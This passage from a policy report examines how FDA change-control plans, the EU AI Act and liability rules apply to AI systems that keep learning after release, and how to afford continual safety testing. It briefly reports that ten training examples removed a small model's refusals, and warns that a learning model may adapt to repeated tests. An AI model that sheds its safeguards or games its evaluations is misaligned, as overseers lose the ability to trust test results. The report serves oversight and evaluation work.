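- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

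Suppose a program looks for suspicious lesions in mammograms. Its plan might allow retraining on new images of the same kind if the new version detects at least as many cancers on an independent test set. If a version passed, the manufacturer could release it without a new application. The manufacturer would probably need a new authorisation if it skipped the agreed test or wanted the program to look for another type of cancer. The plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

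The recommendations are not binding, but the FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell. It also advises manufacturers to tell users that updates may change the device's performance. The 2025 version of the guidance has the same title and keeps the three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes that version's flowchart for deciding how to handle a change.

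The law also sets a baseline. Some manufacturers gain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. This prevents a series of small updates from shifting the standard without FDA review. Once the FDA clears an updated version in a later application, that version can serve as a comparison.

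This approach suits a device with one purpose and answers that doctors can check. Nobody could list every change a general-purpose agent might make to its notes, but a developer could specify what kinds of information the agent may store, how large the store may grow and which tests the agent must keep passing.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

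Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Article 15 adds a duty to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. An example would be a hiring program that learned from the careers of people it had recommended.

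Both sets of rules reward developers for planning changes in advance. They differ mainly in that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the application, whereas under the EU Act many providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. It is also less clear how the EU rule applies to memory. An agent that only adds text to a file changes its behaviour in use, but its provider might argue that the underlying system has stayed the same. It would be safer to judge the change by its effect on behaviour than by whether the weights changed.

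### Who is responsible for a changed model

In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that learning during use would weaken several kinds of regulation. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That amount is a rough guide to a model's abilities at release, but a worse one if the model gains abilities later. Such changes can also take very little computation. In one case, ten training examples removed a small model's refusals.

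Responsibility would also be harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A second company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent's ordinary use then teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it. The developer understands such risks best but no longer controls the model. The second company chose to adapt a general tool for a field with its own risks.

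Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies of a model, which could expose users' private conversations, or for limits on how developers let models change. Limits seem preferable where they work, since they require less surveillance. In either case, dated logs of notes and updates could help courts determine, for example, whether discrimination by an insurance company's model came from the original model, the company's training or later use. Regulating companies instead of models would not avoid the problem if the important changes happened after a model left a regulated company's control.

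### The cost of constant retesting

Full safety evaluations take experts, computing time and often weeks of work. If one cost $100,000, a company that released a new version every five hours would spend about $175 million a year on them. Private versions for thousands of customers would multiply that cost. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan concludes that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. Redwood Research also sees a staffing problem, since the people who audit a deployed model may already be busy with the next one.

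Chan warns that repeated tests can also lose their value if a learning model adapts to them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing a copy, as in the sandbox, and discarding its memory of the test.

To address the cost objection, testers can run cheap checks often and full evaluations only when a drift limit or a deadline requires one. Chan suggests using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which can perform about as well as language-model monitors at a fraction of the cost. Testers can also use metamorphic testing, which checks that a system behaves the same when an irrelevant condition changes. For example, a driverless car should obey traffic laws both by day and by night, and testers can check this consistency even after the laws change. But a car that ignored red lights at all hours would also pass, so metamorphic testing can only supplement other tests.

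The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay expresses the hope that researchers will identify the internal features behind refusals, perhaps 50 of them, and check them after every batch of updates. These checks could reveal damage before it affects behaviour. The tools for this do not yet exist, and internal measures can mislead, as the refusal pattern did in the experiment on three successive updates. For now, internal measures are most useful for deciding when to run behavioural tests.

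*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warns that infrequent testing can miss undesirable changes, and recommends continual evaluation where possible, especially for safety-critical uses. Developers can make thorough testing affordable by updating less often. Twelve releases a year would need 12 full evaluations, costing $1.2 million in the example above, but users would wait longer for fixes to known faults.
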